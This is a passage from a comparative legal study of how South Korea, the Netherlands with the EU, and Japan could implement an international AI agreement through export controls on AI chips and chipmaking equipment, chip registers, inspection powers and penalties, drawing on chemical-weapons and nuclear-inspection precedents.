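The Assembly's most recent relevant amendment to the act is dated 20 February 2024, according to *K-Content Law*, a guide from South Korea's content agency, KOCCA. It took effect on 21 August 2024, according to 김 and 류, who compare its penalties with those in the law on defence procurement. Companies and officials therefore had six months to prepare, on top of the time the bill spent in the Assembly. The new decree followed on 8 October, seven weeks after the amended act took effect.

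Controls on transit and brokering predate this amendment. The 2016 text already required permission to move strategic items through a South Korean port in certain cases, or to broker their sale between two foreign countries. The 2024 decree has separate articles on transit licences and brokering licences, and adds one on conditional licences. It also deletes a series of older articles.

The 2016 act already covered technology transfers from South Korea to a foreign country, and from South Koreans to foreigners anywhere, including inside South Korea. Under the decree, technology can be transferred by e-mail, by telephone, or through training and presentations, as well as on disks or paper.

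The 2026 draft changes the list's entry for AI chips. The existing entry covers chips that have both a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and connections that carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The draft drops the second condition, so a chip that meets the performance threshold would need a licence even if its connections were slower. That threshold is about 38% of an Nvidia H100's score.

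The draft also adds chipmaking equipment, including more lithography machines, the protective films used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and several kinds of machine that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer. Exporters would have to check who the buyer and end user are before applying for a licence. If doubts arose after the sale, they would have to stop further exports to that customer and consult the ministry. Exporters already promise to do both in a form attached to the application, so BKL expects that moving these duties into the notice will change little in their daily work.

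### National core technologies

A second statute, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, covers some of South Korea's chip know-how. Under it, the ministry issues a notice listing "national core technologies", whose leak abroad could harm the country's security and economy. They include know-how for making memory chips. The list had 75 entries in 13 fields before the ministry revised it in July 2024, according to Asialaw.

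The Foreign Trade Act and the Industrial Technology Protection Act have different aims, and a company may need approval under both. Suppose SK Hynix wanted to send its process for stacking high-bandwidth memory to a partner's factory abroad. If the process were both a strategic item and a core technology, the company would have to follow both procedures. If it were only a core technology, only the Industrial Technology Protection Act would apply. Finished memory stacks are goods, so their sale would normally fall under the Foreign Trade Act alone. The Industrial Technology Protection Act also covers some foreign takeovers of companies that hold core technologies, even though a sale of shares doesn't itself send goods or technology abroad.

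A third statute, the Republic of Korea's *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* of high-tech industries (2022), protects a further group of "strategic technologies". Companies find it hard to tell which rules apply. Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms* describes a manufacturer that planned a plant abroad and was asked by a foreign lender to pledge its technology as collateral. The pledge would not itself transfer the technology, but the company worried that it could lead to a leak.

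The Assembly strengthened the protection act on 27 December 2024. The government can now require an official ruling on whether a company holds a core technology, and companies that do must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The maximum fine for leaks was due to rise from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, and prosecutors would have to prove knowledge instead of intent. The ministry scheduled the changes to take effect on 22 July 2025, almost seven months after the vote, according to Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025).

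The protection act would be poorly suited to implementing an AI agreement. Its purpose is to keep valuable know-how in South Korean hands, so it gives the government no clear grounds to refuse a transfer that would breach the treaty but do South Korea no harm. Its approval procedure would also remain in force alongside the treaty controls, and exporters would have to satisfy both.

### Six duties, with memory chips as the example

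The table shows which instrument each duty would probably require. The law's text determines the entries for exports of listed goods and technology, penalties for unlicensed exports and the secrecy of company data. The other entries are inferences from the wording of the act and decree. Duties 6 and 7, on inspectors and training runs, fall outside the Foreign Trade Act. South Korea likewise has separate laws for chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards.

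| Duty | Notice | Decree | Act of the National Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License chip exports | Yes, to list the chips | Advisable, to name the agreement | No |
| 2. License exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Yes, for exports | Probably, for servicing | For sales inside South Korea and repairs by foreign subsidiaries |
| 3. Control transfers of technology and model weights | Yes | Possibly, for weights | Probably not |
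| 4. Control remote access to computing power | Yes | Probably, to cover the service | For foreign-owned companies in South Korea |
| 5. Register chips and report their production and transfer | For exported chips | Possibly, for data requests | For a compulsory register of chips in South Korea |
| 8. Punish breaches and share information with the treaty body | No | No | For new offences, and probably for sharing company data |

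For duty 1, the ministry could control most AI chips by keeping or lowering the threshold in the present entry. That entry would not cover high-bandwidth memory, because the threshold is based on processing performance and memory chips only store and deliver data. South Korean companies often sell this memory separately, for other companies to mount beside a processor. If the agreement covered those sales, the ministry would need a separate entry based on a measure such as capacity or speed, which it could add by notice.

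The same notice could cover the machines that make and stack memory, as the first half of duty 2 requires. Servicing is harder to cover because the 2017 decree excludes from control the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that already have an export licence. To stop an engineer from teaching a foreign factory how to maintain its machines, the government would have to remove this exclusion by decree.

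A repair that passes on no technology would count only as a service. Articles 5 and 11 cover services only if a decree specifies them, so the president might have to add chipmaking equipment repair to the decree. The minister could then restrict it by notice. As in Japan, only the legislature could extend the rules to a foreign subsidiary that uses local staff and parts, or to a toolmaker that sells a stacking machine to a memory plant in South Korea.

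South Korea is in a somewhat stronger position than Japan on duty 3. Japan's rule depends mostly on residence, whereas South Korea's refers to transfers from a South Korean national to "a foreigner", inside or outside the country. Read literally, South Korea's rule would require a manager at a memory plant to get permission to teach a listed process to a foreign colleague who had lived in Seoul for years.

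Model weights raise the same problem in Korea as in Japan, because the decree defines controlled technology as technology for developing, making or using particular goods. But the Foreign Trade Act also covers intangible goods in electronic form if a decree specifies them, so the government could try to list weights as a product instead of as know-how for a machine. If the decree's current definition of electronic goods is too narrow, the president could widen it.

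The act might also apply when a company copies controlled weights to its own server abroad, for example in Malaysia. Article 19 refers to a "transfer from Korea to a foreign country" and does not expressly require a buyer or a contract, whereas FEFA requires a transaction. The company would argue that a transfer needs someone to receive the weights, and a court would have to decide.

In 2021 the Daejeon District Court fined two defendants 5 million and 4 million won for exporting source code without a licence, according to Chambers. They had a licence to export surveillance cameras and the cameras' software to Vietnam, but had left the source code out of the application because they knew it would be hard to license. They stored the code on an external hard drive and exported it anyway.

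For duty 4, a data centre in Seoul that rents computing time to a customer abroad exports a service. The government could use Article 5 or 11 to require permission above a certain amount of computing power, if the decree's list of services already covers data centres or the president adds them. Neither article expressly mentions renting out equipment that stays in the country, and the American dispute over the same question suggests that a South Korean cloud company would challenge the rule.

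It would be harder to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips through a subsidiary incorporated in Seoul. The Foreign Trade Act treats a company established under South Korean law as South Korean, so the rental would be a domestic transaction. The rule on transfers to foreigners inside the country applies only to technology, and the decree's definition of technology does not cover computing time. The Assembly would have to add a test based on ownership.

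Article 9 is the most useful provision for duty 5. When South Korea needs data to honour a treaty concerning trade, the minister may request it from public agencies, companies and other organisations, under conditions set by decree. The request does not have to concern a particular export or be addressed to an exporter. The minister could plausibly ask Samsung and SK Hynix how much high-bandwidth memory they had produced and where they had sent it.

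But the article provides only for requests and sets no penalty of its own for a company that declines. It also applies only to treaties "concerning trade", and a university that bought 200 processors from a dealer in Busan could argue that its computer room has nothing to do with trade. Reporting within 120 days, as MIRI's draft requires, would need a firmer duty. The government would probably go to the Assembly for one, as it did for the recent change to the Industrial Technology Protection Act, when it wanted companies to register technology they held inside the country.

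Officials could license chip exports on condition that the exporter report where the buyer has installed the memory. Violating a licence condition is a crime under Article 53, so the ministry could enforce this requirement without a new act. The Foreign Trade Act gives officials no comparable power over production. Article 23 lets the minister halt a shipment of strategic items to prevent an illegal export, but it does not let the minister halt manufacturing. If the agreement required South Korea to stop making chips that inspectors could not track, the Assembly would have to pass a law granting that power.

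The Act already imposes the penalties needed for duty 8 on unlicensed exports. The maximum is five years in prison or a fine of three times the value of the goods, so an illegal shipment of memory worth 10 billion won could bring a fine of 30 billion won. If the exporter acted for proliferation purposes, the maximum rises to seven years or five times the value. Companies are also liable for what their employees do, and the ministry can bar offenders from exporting strategic items for up to three years.

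Courts rarely go that far. *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), by the law firm Yulchon, notes that even large cases often end in suspended sentences or fines, which raises doubts about deterrence. Customs officers found illegal exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won in the first five months of 2026, according to Yoon & Yang. Other parties to an AI agreement might ask for stricter sentencing, which a notice cannot provide.

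The act's restrictions on sharing company data are its clearest obstacle to an AI treaty. Article 27 forbids officials who work on strategic items from disclosing a company's trade secrets without its consent. Article 9 applies a similar rule even to data collected to carry out a trade treaty. A South Korean official who sent the treaty body a list of SK Hynix's customers could therefore break the law.

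The government could ask companies to consent to disclosure, or make consent a condition of each licence. It could also argue that the agreement, which has the same effect as domestic law under Article 6 of the constitution, overrides the older secrecy rules. Officials who relied on this untested argument would be taking a personal risk, and companies would probably sue. An amendment allowing disclosure to the treaty body would settle the matter, and the Assembly could use it to decide which secrets South Korea should keep out of the reports.

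## Dutch strategic-goods rules and the EU regulation above them

The Dutch trade minister can restrict exports of a chipmaking machine overnight. On Friday 6 September 2024 the minister published a licence requirement for a further class of lithography machines, and it took effect the next day. But this power depends on a European Union regulation that the Netherlands cannot change by itself. An AI agreement might require controls on repairing machines abroad and on renting computing power to foreigners. The minister and the Dutch parliament probably cannot impose either control, so Dutch ratification could have to wait for a vote in the European Parliament.

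### From Brussels to the minister's desk

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It applies directly in every member state, so the Dutch parliament did not have to turn it into Dutch law. The EU sets the rules and the control list, and each government decides on licence applications from its own exporters. A Dutch company applies to Dutch Customs, and its licence is valid throughout the EU.

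| Instrument | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2021/821 | Exports of dual-use items from the EU, and related brokering, transit and technical assistance | The European Parliament and the Council (the member governments), on a proposal from the European Commission |
| Annex I to the regulation | The common control list | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
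| General Customs Act | Goods that cross the customs border; gives the Strategic Goods Decree its statutory basis | The Dutch parliament |
| Strategic Services Act | Services connected with controlled goods, such as technical assistance and electronic transfers | The Dutch parliament |
| Strategic Goods Decree | How the Netherlands applies the EU regulation to goods; the minister's power to control extra items | The Dutch cabinet, after advice from the Council of State |
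| Ministerial regulations | The extra items that need a Dutch licence | The minister responsible for foreign trade |

Japan and South Korea can both restrict exports because a treaty requires it. The Dutch minister's power is narrower. Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree, which relies on Article 9 of the EU regulation, lets the minister ban or require a licence for exports of unlisted dual-use items only for reasons of public security or human rights.

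The Dutch parliament probably could not add treaties as a further ground, because the EU adopted the regulation under its power over the common commercial policy. Member states may legislate in that field only where the EU lets them.

The same division affects ratification. The Netherlands probably could not accept an agreement's articles on chip exports on its own. The EU would have to join the agreement or authorise its members to ratify it. The articles on inspectors and training runs have less to do with trade, so the Dutch parliament would have to approve the agreement as well. Nuclear safeguards are a partial precedent, although nuclear energy has its own European treaty. In September 1998 the member states and the Commission signed protocols that oblige the states to report transfers of certain equipment.

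### How the EU control list changes

Under Article 17, the Commission amends Annex I to match commitments that member states have accepted in the export control regimes "or by ratification of relevant international treaties". It first consults national experts. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that by two more months. The Commission received this power for five years from September 2021, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

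The Commission could therefore add the chips and machines covered by an AI agreement to the list without new EU legislation. But the provision seems to be worded for agreements that have already been ratified. If the Commission had to wait for ratification, the member states could be in breach of the agreement until the list was updated.

The 2025 update suggests a way round this. Russia has blocked changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list since 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all committed to control additional items. The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September and published it on 14 November, after the two months for objections had passed, as the University of Liège's *Publication of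 the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes. The list took effect the next day, 176 days after the governments notified the Commission.

Governments could perhaps accept the technical annex of an AI agreement in the same way before ratifying. However, the Commission said the states had accepted the 2025 commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", so an exporter could argue that the method works only for an existing regime.

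The new entries cover quantum computers, etching and lithography machines, and chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. South Korea's draft of July 2026 would adopt the same test for chips. The worked example in the EU entry contradicts the entry's own formula. It gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second as enough to reach 6,000, but under the formula that speed scores 4,800, and reaching 6,000 takes 375 trillion. A company whose chip falls between those two speeds would be wise to ask Customs before shipping it.

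The Commission must evaluate the whole regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, which may lead to a wider reform. A government that wanted EU controls on repairs or remote computing could raise them then.

### National lists

Article 9 lets a member state control extra items without waiting for the Commission. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states and give its reasons. The Commission publishes the national lists together, as it did in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

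A national list would be easy to avoid if other EU countries ignored it. If the Netherlands controlled a machine that was not in Annex I, a dealer could drive it to Antwerp and ship it from there, because goods move freely inside the EU. Article 10 lets Belgium require a licence based on the Dutch list, but only after the Belgian authorities have told the exporter that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If they don't know about the sale, the machine can leave without a licence.

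By late 2025 at least seven member states had national lists for emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells, and the lists differed in wording and coverage. Such lists would be a weak way to carry out an AI agreement, because smugglers could export through the country with the narrowest list. They are more useful as a stopgap until the Commission updates Annex I.

### The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

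The Netherlands used Article 9 in this way for chipmaking equipment. The minister published the original rule, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023. It took effect on 1 September and covered certain deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, several machines that deposit thin layers on wafers, and the protective films used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

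The lithography entry depends on a formula for the finest pattern a machine can print:

smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The EU's older entry and the Dutch rule both apply to machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Both calculate the smallest feature by multiplying the wavelength of the light by a constant, K, and dividing by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The EU entry sets K at 0.35 and the Dutch rule sets it at 0.25. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so the EU formula gives 50 nanometres, which is outside the limit, and the Dutch formula gives 36, which is inside it.

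The Dutch rule's second test narrowed the group to machines with an overlay error (the misalignment between one printed layer and the next) of at most 1.50 nanometres.

The 2024 extension raised that figure to 2.40 nanometres, which brought in older models. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the ministry involved the industry in preparing the change and brought it into force after one day to limit harm to companies. The ministry expected only nine applications at first. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was not an export ban.

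The minister published the next extension on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. It added inspection and measuring equipment, more deposition and cleaning machines, and software for designing lithography patterns. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by at least 1%, so an upgrade to a machine already in a foreign factory may need a licence. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) cites the Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis, alongside the decree, because Dutch law treats strategic goods and services separately.

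Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024) contains a separate Dutch list that covered other emerging technologies, including advanced AI chips, from 1 December 2024. The Netherlands controlled these chips almost a year before the EU did. When the new Annex I took over the entries in November 2025, the government had to withdraw that list and shorten the one for chipmaking equipment. It did so on 24 November and backdated the change to 15 November, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Customs replaced the existing licences with EU ones, so companies did not have to reapply.

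The Dutch list still covers the output upgrades, the inspection equipment, and machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The Dutch parliament did not vote on any of these changes.

### Who would have to act

The table applies the same test to the Netherlands as to Japan and South Korea. The entries for exports of listed items follow directly from the regulation's text, while those for repairs, weights, computing power and data-sharing are inferences from its wording. Duties 6 and 7, on inspectors and training runs, fall outside these rules.

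| Duty | Dutch minister | Dutch parliament | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License chip exports | Yes, on public-security grounds | No | Commission, to add chips to the common list |
| 2. License exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Yes, for machines and special parts | For sales inside the Netherlands | Parliament and Council, for most repairs abroad |
| 3. Control transfers of technology and model weights | Yes for technology; possibly for weights | No | Parliament and Council, if weights are neither software nor technology |
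| 4. Control remote access to computing power | No | Only through rules for all customers | Parliament and Council, for rules aimed at foreign customers |
| 5. Register chips and report their production and transfer | Exporters' records only | For a register of chips in the Netherlands | Commission, or Parliament and Council, to license sales between member states |
| 8. Punish breaches and share information with the treaty body | No | For new offences and for data collected under Dutch law | Parliament and Council, for data that governments exchange under the regulation |

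### Exports of chips and machines

The minister could meet most of duty 1 with a new national list. If the agreement set a threshold below 6,000, the list could cover the additional chips within days.

Controls on phone processors, which MIRI's draft would also restrict, are harder to justify on security grounds. In 2023 the ministry read "public security" broadly, to include international peace and stability and the long-term interests of allies, but it was writing about a handful of highly specialised machines. The Commission's route would be safer for ordinary processors, because it depends on the states' commitments rather than on a Dutch security risk.

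Dutch officials would also have a clear ground for refusing sales to countries outside the agreement, because Article 15 of the regulation requires them to consider the Netherlands' obligations under treaties it has ratified. It is less clear that they could let the United States and China decide, as MIRI's draft would require for machines. The regulation assigns the decision to national authorities, and a Dutch rule binding them to a foreign veto might need the EU legislature's consent.

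The EU's general authorisations let companies export certain items to certain countries without applying for a licence each time. If one of them covered the treaty's chips, the government could not give the treaty body 14 days' notice of each sale. The Commission can remove items from the general authorisations with a delegated act.

The Netherlands would also depend on its neighbours' licensing offices. A German company that exports chips from a warehouse in Rotterdam applies for its licence in Germany. For most destinations the German authorities must consult the Dutch ones, and a Dutch objection made within ten working days binds them.

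For duty 2, the Dutch rule already covers new machines and the parts and accessories specially designed for them. It might not cover a general-purpose pump or cable, even one that a lithography machine cannot run without.

### Repairs to machines already abroad

More than 300 ASML systems operate in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without maintenance, the factories using them would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on repairs would affect them sooner than a ban on new sales.

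The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US restrictions and threatens to end servicing in China if they do not. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026 and insisted that export controls were a national decision.

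For repairs, however, EU law largely decides whether a licence is needed. The regulation's definition of technical assistance includes repairs and maintenance, whether the engineer travels from the Netherlands or gives advice by phone. But Article 8 requires a licence only for assistance connected with certain uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. Repairing a machine in a commercial memory-chip factory would not normally be assistance for such a use. Article 8 also exempts the minimum work needed to maintain or repair an item that left the EU with an export licence.

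The minister can still control what the engineer brings or sends. Special parts, software and repair instructions for listed machines may need licences, although the EU list has a similar exemption for know-how and software.

The exemption for repair know-how may not cover some older machines. It applies if the goods are uncontrolled or their export "has been authorised". A machine that ASML shipped before September 2023 may have needed no licence then but would need one now, so it arguably meets neither condition. ASML might therefore need a licence to send repair instructions to that machine's owner, but not to send the same instructions to the owner of a newer, licensed machine.

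These rules do not cover an engineer who fixes a fault with a general-purpose part and explains nothing. The Commission cannot close this gap, because its delegated power covers only the lists. Article 8 lets member states extend the controls to unlisted items, or to cases where the provider suspects a problem, but only for the same military and weapons uses. The preamble places cross-border technical assistance within the EU's competence, so a general Dutch licence requirement for repairs would probably conflict with the regulation. To close the gap, the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 8.

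Even an amendment might not cover ASML's subsidiaries abroad, since the regulation applies to providers who work from the EU or are resident or established there. FEFA has the same gap.

The 150 days in the American bill are too short for such a change. Even the 2025 list update, which changed none of the regulation's articles, took longer. The minister could, however, restrict more machines within the 150 days.

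### Technology and model weights

The regulation is stronger than FEFA on electronic transfers. Under Article 2, sending software or technology to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available online to someone there. Unlike FEFA, which requires a transaction, the regulation applies even without a sale or a second party, so a Dutch developer that copied controlled weights to its own server in Malaysia would need a licence. The preamble suggests making licences for transfers to a cloud easier to obtain.

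The minister could try to put weights on the Dutch list, but the rule on electronic exports covers only software and technology. As under FEFA, it is uncertain whether weights count as either. If a court decided that they did not, Parliament and the Council would have to change the definition.

As in Japan, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its weights. The Dutch list takes its public-domain exemption from Annex I. The minister could probably narrow this exemption for a Dutch entry, but the Commission would find it harder to do so for the whole EU without an international commitment.

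The rules on transfers inside the country are weaker than South Korea's. The EU regulation covers help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU, but it treats that help as technical assistance, which again is controlled only if it is linked to weapons or military use. The rule does not cover help given to a foreign engineer who has settled in Eindhoven.

### Rented computing power

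As in Japan, a data centre in Amsterdam that rents processors to a company in Singapore exports neither chips nor technology.

The definition of technical assistance ends with "any other technical service", which might include renting out listed chips. If the Dutch authorities knew that a customer was designing a nuclear weapon, they could perhaps use Article 8 to require a licence. Article 8 would not cover a company training a commercial model above the treaty's limit.

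The minister also could not use Article 9, because it applies to exports of items. The EU regulation has no equivalent of FEFA's treaty power for services.

The Dutch parliament could regulate data centres as domestic businesses, with the same rules for every customer. A licence that applied only to customers outside the EU would restrict trade in services, which falls under the EU's common commercial policy. The European Parliament and the Council would therefore have to create it, perhaps by adding remote access to the regulation's definition of an export.

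Like a Japanese or South Korean rule, an EU rule would need an ownership test. Otherwise, a Chinese company could rent the chips through a subsidiary in Dublin.

### Chips that move inside the EU

A Dutch distributor can sell 10,000 AI chips to a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence. ASML can also ship a machine to a factory in Ireland without one, because the Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment does not cover sales to other EU member states. MIRI's draft would require the chips to be tracked and the Executive Council to consent to the ASML shipment.

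Member states may require a licence for a transfer to another EU country only if the seller or the authorities know that the goods will end up outside the EU, the export itself needs a licence, and the goods will not be processed in the second country. Eleven member states have such requirements, according to National Law Review. They would stop a dealer who openly planned to export chips through Antwerp, but not a sale to a real customer in Frankfurt.

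The exception is Annex IV, a short list of especially sensitive items that need a licence even between member states. If AI chips were added to it, a sale from Rotterdam to Frankfurt would need a licence. It is unclear whether the Commission could add them alone. Article 17 empowers it to amend Annex IV, but explicitly covers only changes that follow from an amendment to Annex I for items already on both lists. To be safe, the Commission might ask Parliament and the Council to make the change. According to the preamble, controls within the EU should help states meet their reporting duties under the nuclear protocols of 1998. This would support using Annex IV for an AI agreement too.

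For duty 5, the regulation requires only record-keeping. Exporters must record what they sold, how much and to whom, keep the records for at least five years and show them to the authorities on request. For transfers of listed items within the EU, sellers must keep documents for at least three years and state on the invoice that the goods are controlled if they leave the EU. Officials could use these documents to trace a shipment, but not to find out who owns which chips today.

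Article 11 also lets member states demand extra information about transfers to other EU countries, but only for encryption and similar products. The Dutch parliament could probably still create a general register of chips on Dutch territory, as long as the duty to register depended on owning the chips and did not work as a border control.

### Penalties and company data

EU member states set their own penalties for breaking the regulation, but Article 25 requires these to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Netherlands must therefore already punish unlicensed exports. If the Commission added chips to Annex I, the penalties would cover unlicensed chip exports without a new Dutch act. The Dutch parliament would, however, have to create an offence for false entries in a chip register.

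The regulation's rules on sharing information also apply only within the EU. Governments and the Commission exchange data on licences, refusals and suspicious buyers through a secure system, and they must protect commercially sensitive information. The regulation has no provision for passing the data to an outside body that would forward it to Washington and Beijing.

The Dutch parliament could allow officials to share what they collect under Dutch law, such as register entries. The European Parliament and the Council would probably have to authorise disclosure of data that other member states supplied. Otherwise, the Netherlands could send abroad a German chipmaker's customer list that Germany had collected in confidence.

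## Laws for inspections, chip registers and training limits

In 1994 the Dutch government was preparing to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and subjects chemical plants to international inspection. A 1963 decree already controlled exports of many of the chemicals involved, and the government planned to add the convention's trade restrictions to it. But the Import and Export Act gave the government no power to make companies report their imports and exports. Its explanatory memorandum, Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, gives this as a reason for including the reporting duty in a new act.

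Export-control law would leave a similar gap under an AI agreement. If a company buys chips from a domestic dealer and trains a model for its own use, officials have no licence application to refuse or conditions to enforce.

The inspection powers in these laws also belong to national officials. A government could invite foreign inspectors as guests if a company agreed, and it might make consent a condition of an export licence. Neither method would give inspectors access to a data centre whose owner exported nothing and refused. The Dutch constitution also requires an act of parliament, or rules made under one, before anyone can enter a home without the occupant's consent.

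### Japan's chemical weapons act

Article VII of the convention requires each party to pass penal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory, and its nationals abroad, from doing what the convention forbids to states. The official Japanese text gives a party 30 days after the convention binds it to declare its relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body. A government that still lacked the legal power to collect this information would probably miss the deadline.

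Japan met these duties with a separate statute, the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, Japanese Law Translation). Article 3 bans anyone from making, possessing or transferring chemical weapons. It also bans handling toxic chemicals for the purpose of making such weapons, so handling the same chemical can be legal or criminal depending on the purpose.

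The act sorts chemicals by risk. It calls the most dangerous, such as sarin, "specific chemicals". A company needs a licence from METI to make them and another to use them. It must tell METI the purpose, method, place and period of use. Manufacturers may normally make only what a licensed user needs. The chemicals may pass only between licensed companies, and METI must be notified of each transfer.

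METI must refuse a manufacturing licence if it would push Japan's total production capacity above the convention's limit. A similar rule for use licences covers the total quantity in the country. An AI statute could copy these rules almost word for word if an agreement capped each country's computing power as well as individual training runs.

Chemicals with more civilian uses face lighter rules. METI official Kubo (2013) gives phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as examples. Companies need no licence for these "designated chemicals", but above set quantities they must report how much they expect to make the following year and, afterwards, how much they made. They also report exports and imports. METI passes the figures to the OPCW, which uses them to choose which plants to inspect.

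Licensed manufacturers must also keep a journal of what they made, who received it and how much remains in stock. The journal is the closest existing model for a chip register because it covers goods that never leave Japan.

Article 30 lets inspectors appointed by the OPCW enter places where companies handle the relevant chemicals, and other places the OPCW designates. They may photograph documents, question people and take small samples without paying for them. A METI official must be present, and in some cases a Foreign Ministry official as well. Article 31 lets inspectors install seals and monitoring devices in a licensed manufacturer's plant and makes it an offence to damage them without good reason.

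Article 33 separately gives METI's own staff the power to inspect licensed companies. The drafters evidently thought that neither this power nor a treaty binding on Japan was enough to let foreign inspectors into a factory.

The act has no article on confidentiality, so protection comes mainly from the convention, which requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and to keep what it learns secret. This was workable because the OPCW employs international civil servants who may not take instructions from any government. MIRI's draft AI agreement would give the treaty body's information to the United States and China, so a Japanese AI statute could not rely on the treaty for confidentiality.

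Using a chemical weapon can bring life imprisonment, and making a specific chemical without a licence can bring up to three years in prison. Refusing an international inspector brings only a fine of up to ¥300,000, a fraction of the price of one leading AI chip. A fine that size would not deter a data-centre operator from refusing inspection to hide a forbidden training run.

### The dates and the sarin attack

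Japan signed the convention on 13 January 1993 and ratified it on 15 September 1995, 32 months later. The implementing act dates from 5 April 1995, and the Diet approved the convention on 28 April. This followed the usual law-first practice, except that the act came slightly before the treaty vote.

On 20 March 1995, 16 days before the act, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway. According to METI's *Chemical Weapons*, the government brought the controls on sarin and similar chemicals into force on 5 May, without waiting for the convention, to prevent another attack. The reporting and inspection rules took effect later, most of them when the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

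The bill must have been largely ready before the attack, because ministries could hardly have drafted 48 articles, with several levels of control and a system for foreign inspections, in 16 days. The attack may have hurried the Diet's vote, and it certainly changed when the law took effect, but this case is poor evidence that Japan can write an inspection law quickly in a crisis.

### The Dutch and Korean acts

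The Netherlands approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and passed the act implementing it on the same day, 8 June 1995 (Staatsblad, *Rijkswet van 8 juni 1995*, 1995; Bulletin of Acts and Decrees of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, 1995). The Upper House had considered the two bills together. The government brought the implementing act into force by decree in April 1997, to coincide with the convention taking effect.

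The bill that reached the Upper House, Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (1995), gives international inspectors wider access than Dutch officials have. Dutch officials supervising the act need the occupant's consent to enter a home. In a challenge inspection, in which one state asks the OPCW to investigate another, international inspectors may enter "every place" they consider necessary, including homes, without a Dutch warrant. The government argued that no Dutch authority should decide beforehand whether such an inspection was justified, because the Chemical Weapons Convention left that judgment to the inspectors.

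A Dutch team must accompany the inspectors. Its leader can demand cooperation from anyone and call the police if someone obstructs the inspectors. The government modelled these provisions on its 1991 act for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so Dutch drafters would have two acts to work from for an AI agreement. A researcher's home might matter in MIRI's challenge inspections too, since a laptop can hold a model's weights.

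New duties also need staff. The Dutch government told the Lower House in March 1995 that its economic inspection service could not spare enough people for the extra work and that the 1995 budget included money to expand the service, according to the Tweede Kamer.

South Korea joined the convention in 1997 and passed laws to carry it out, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper*. A United Nations table of national laws lists a 2006 version whose title covers the production, export and import of certain chemicals and biological agents. South Korea thus also went beyond the Foreign Trade Act by regulating production.

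### Nuclear inspections after 1997

The nuclear precedent concerns a different problem, because Japan and South Korea already admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Those inspectors mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements.

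The protocol requires a state to report more, including a description of every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the companies that make certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The state may shield commercially sensitive information, as long as the inspectors can still answer their questions.

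The duty on equipment makers is the most useful part for an AI agreement. A law that regulates only holders of nuclear material would not cover a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but never handles uranium. Likewise, a law that regulates only data centres would not cover a factory that makes lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory.

Japan signed its protocol in December 1998. In 1999 it amended its nuclear reactor regulation act to require companies to report these wider activities and to let inspectors enter the additional places. The protocol took effect that December. South Korea signed in June 1999, but its protocol took effect only in February 2004. It is unclear from these dates how much of the delay came from legislation, so they are not a sound estimate of how long South Korea needs to pass an inspection law.

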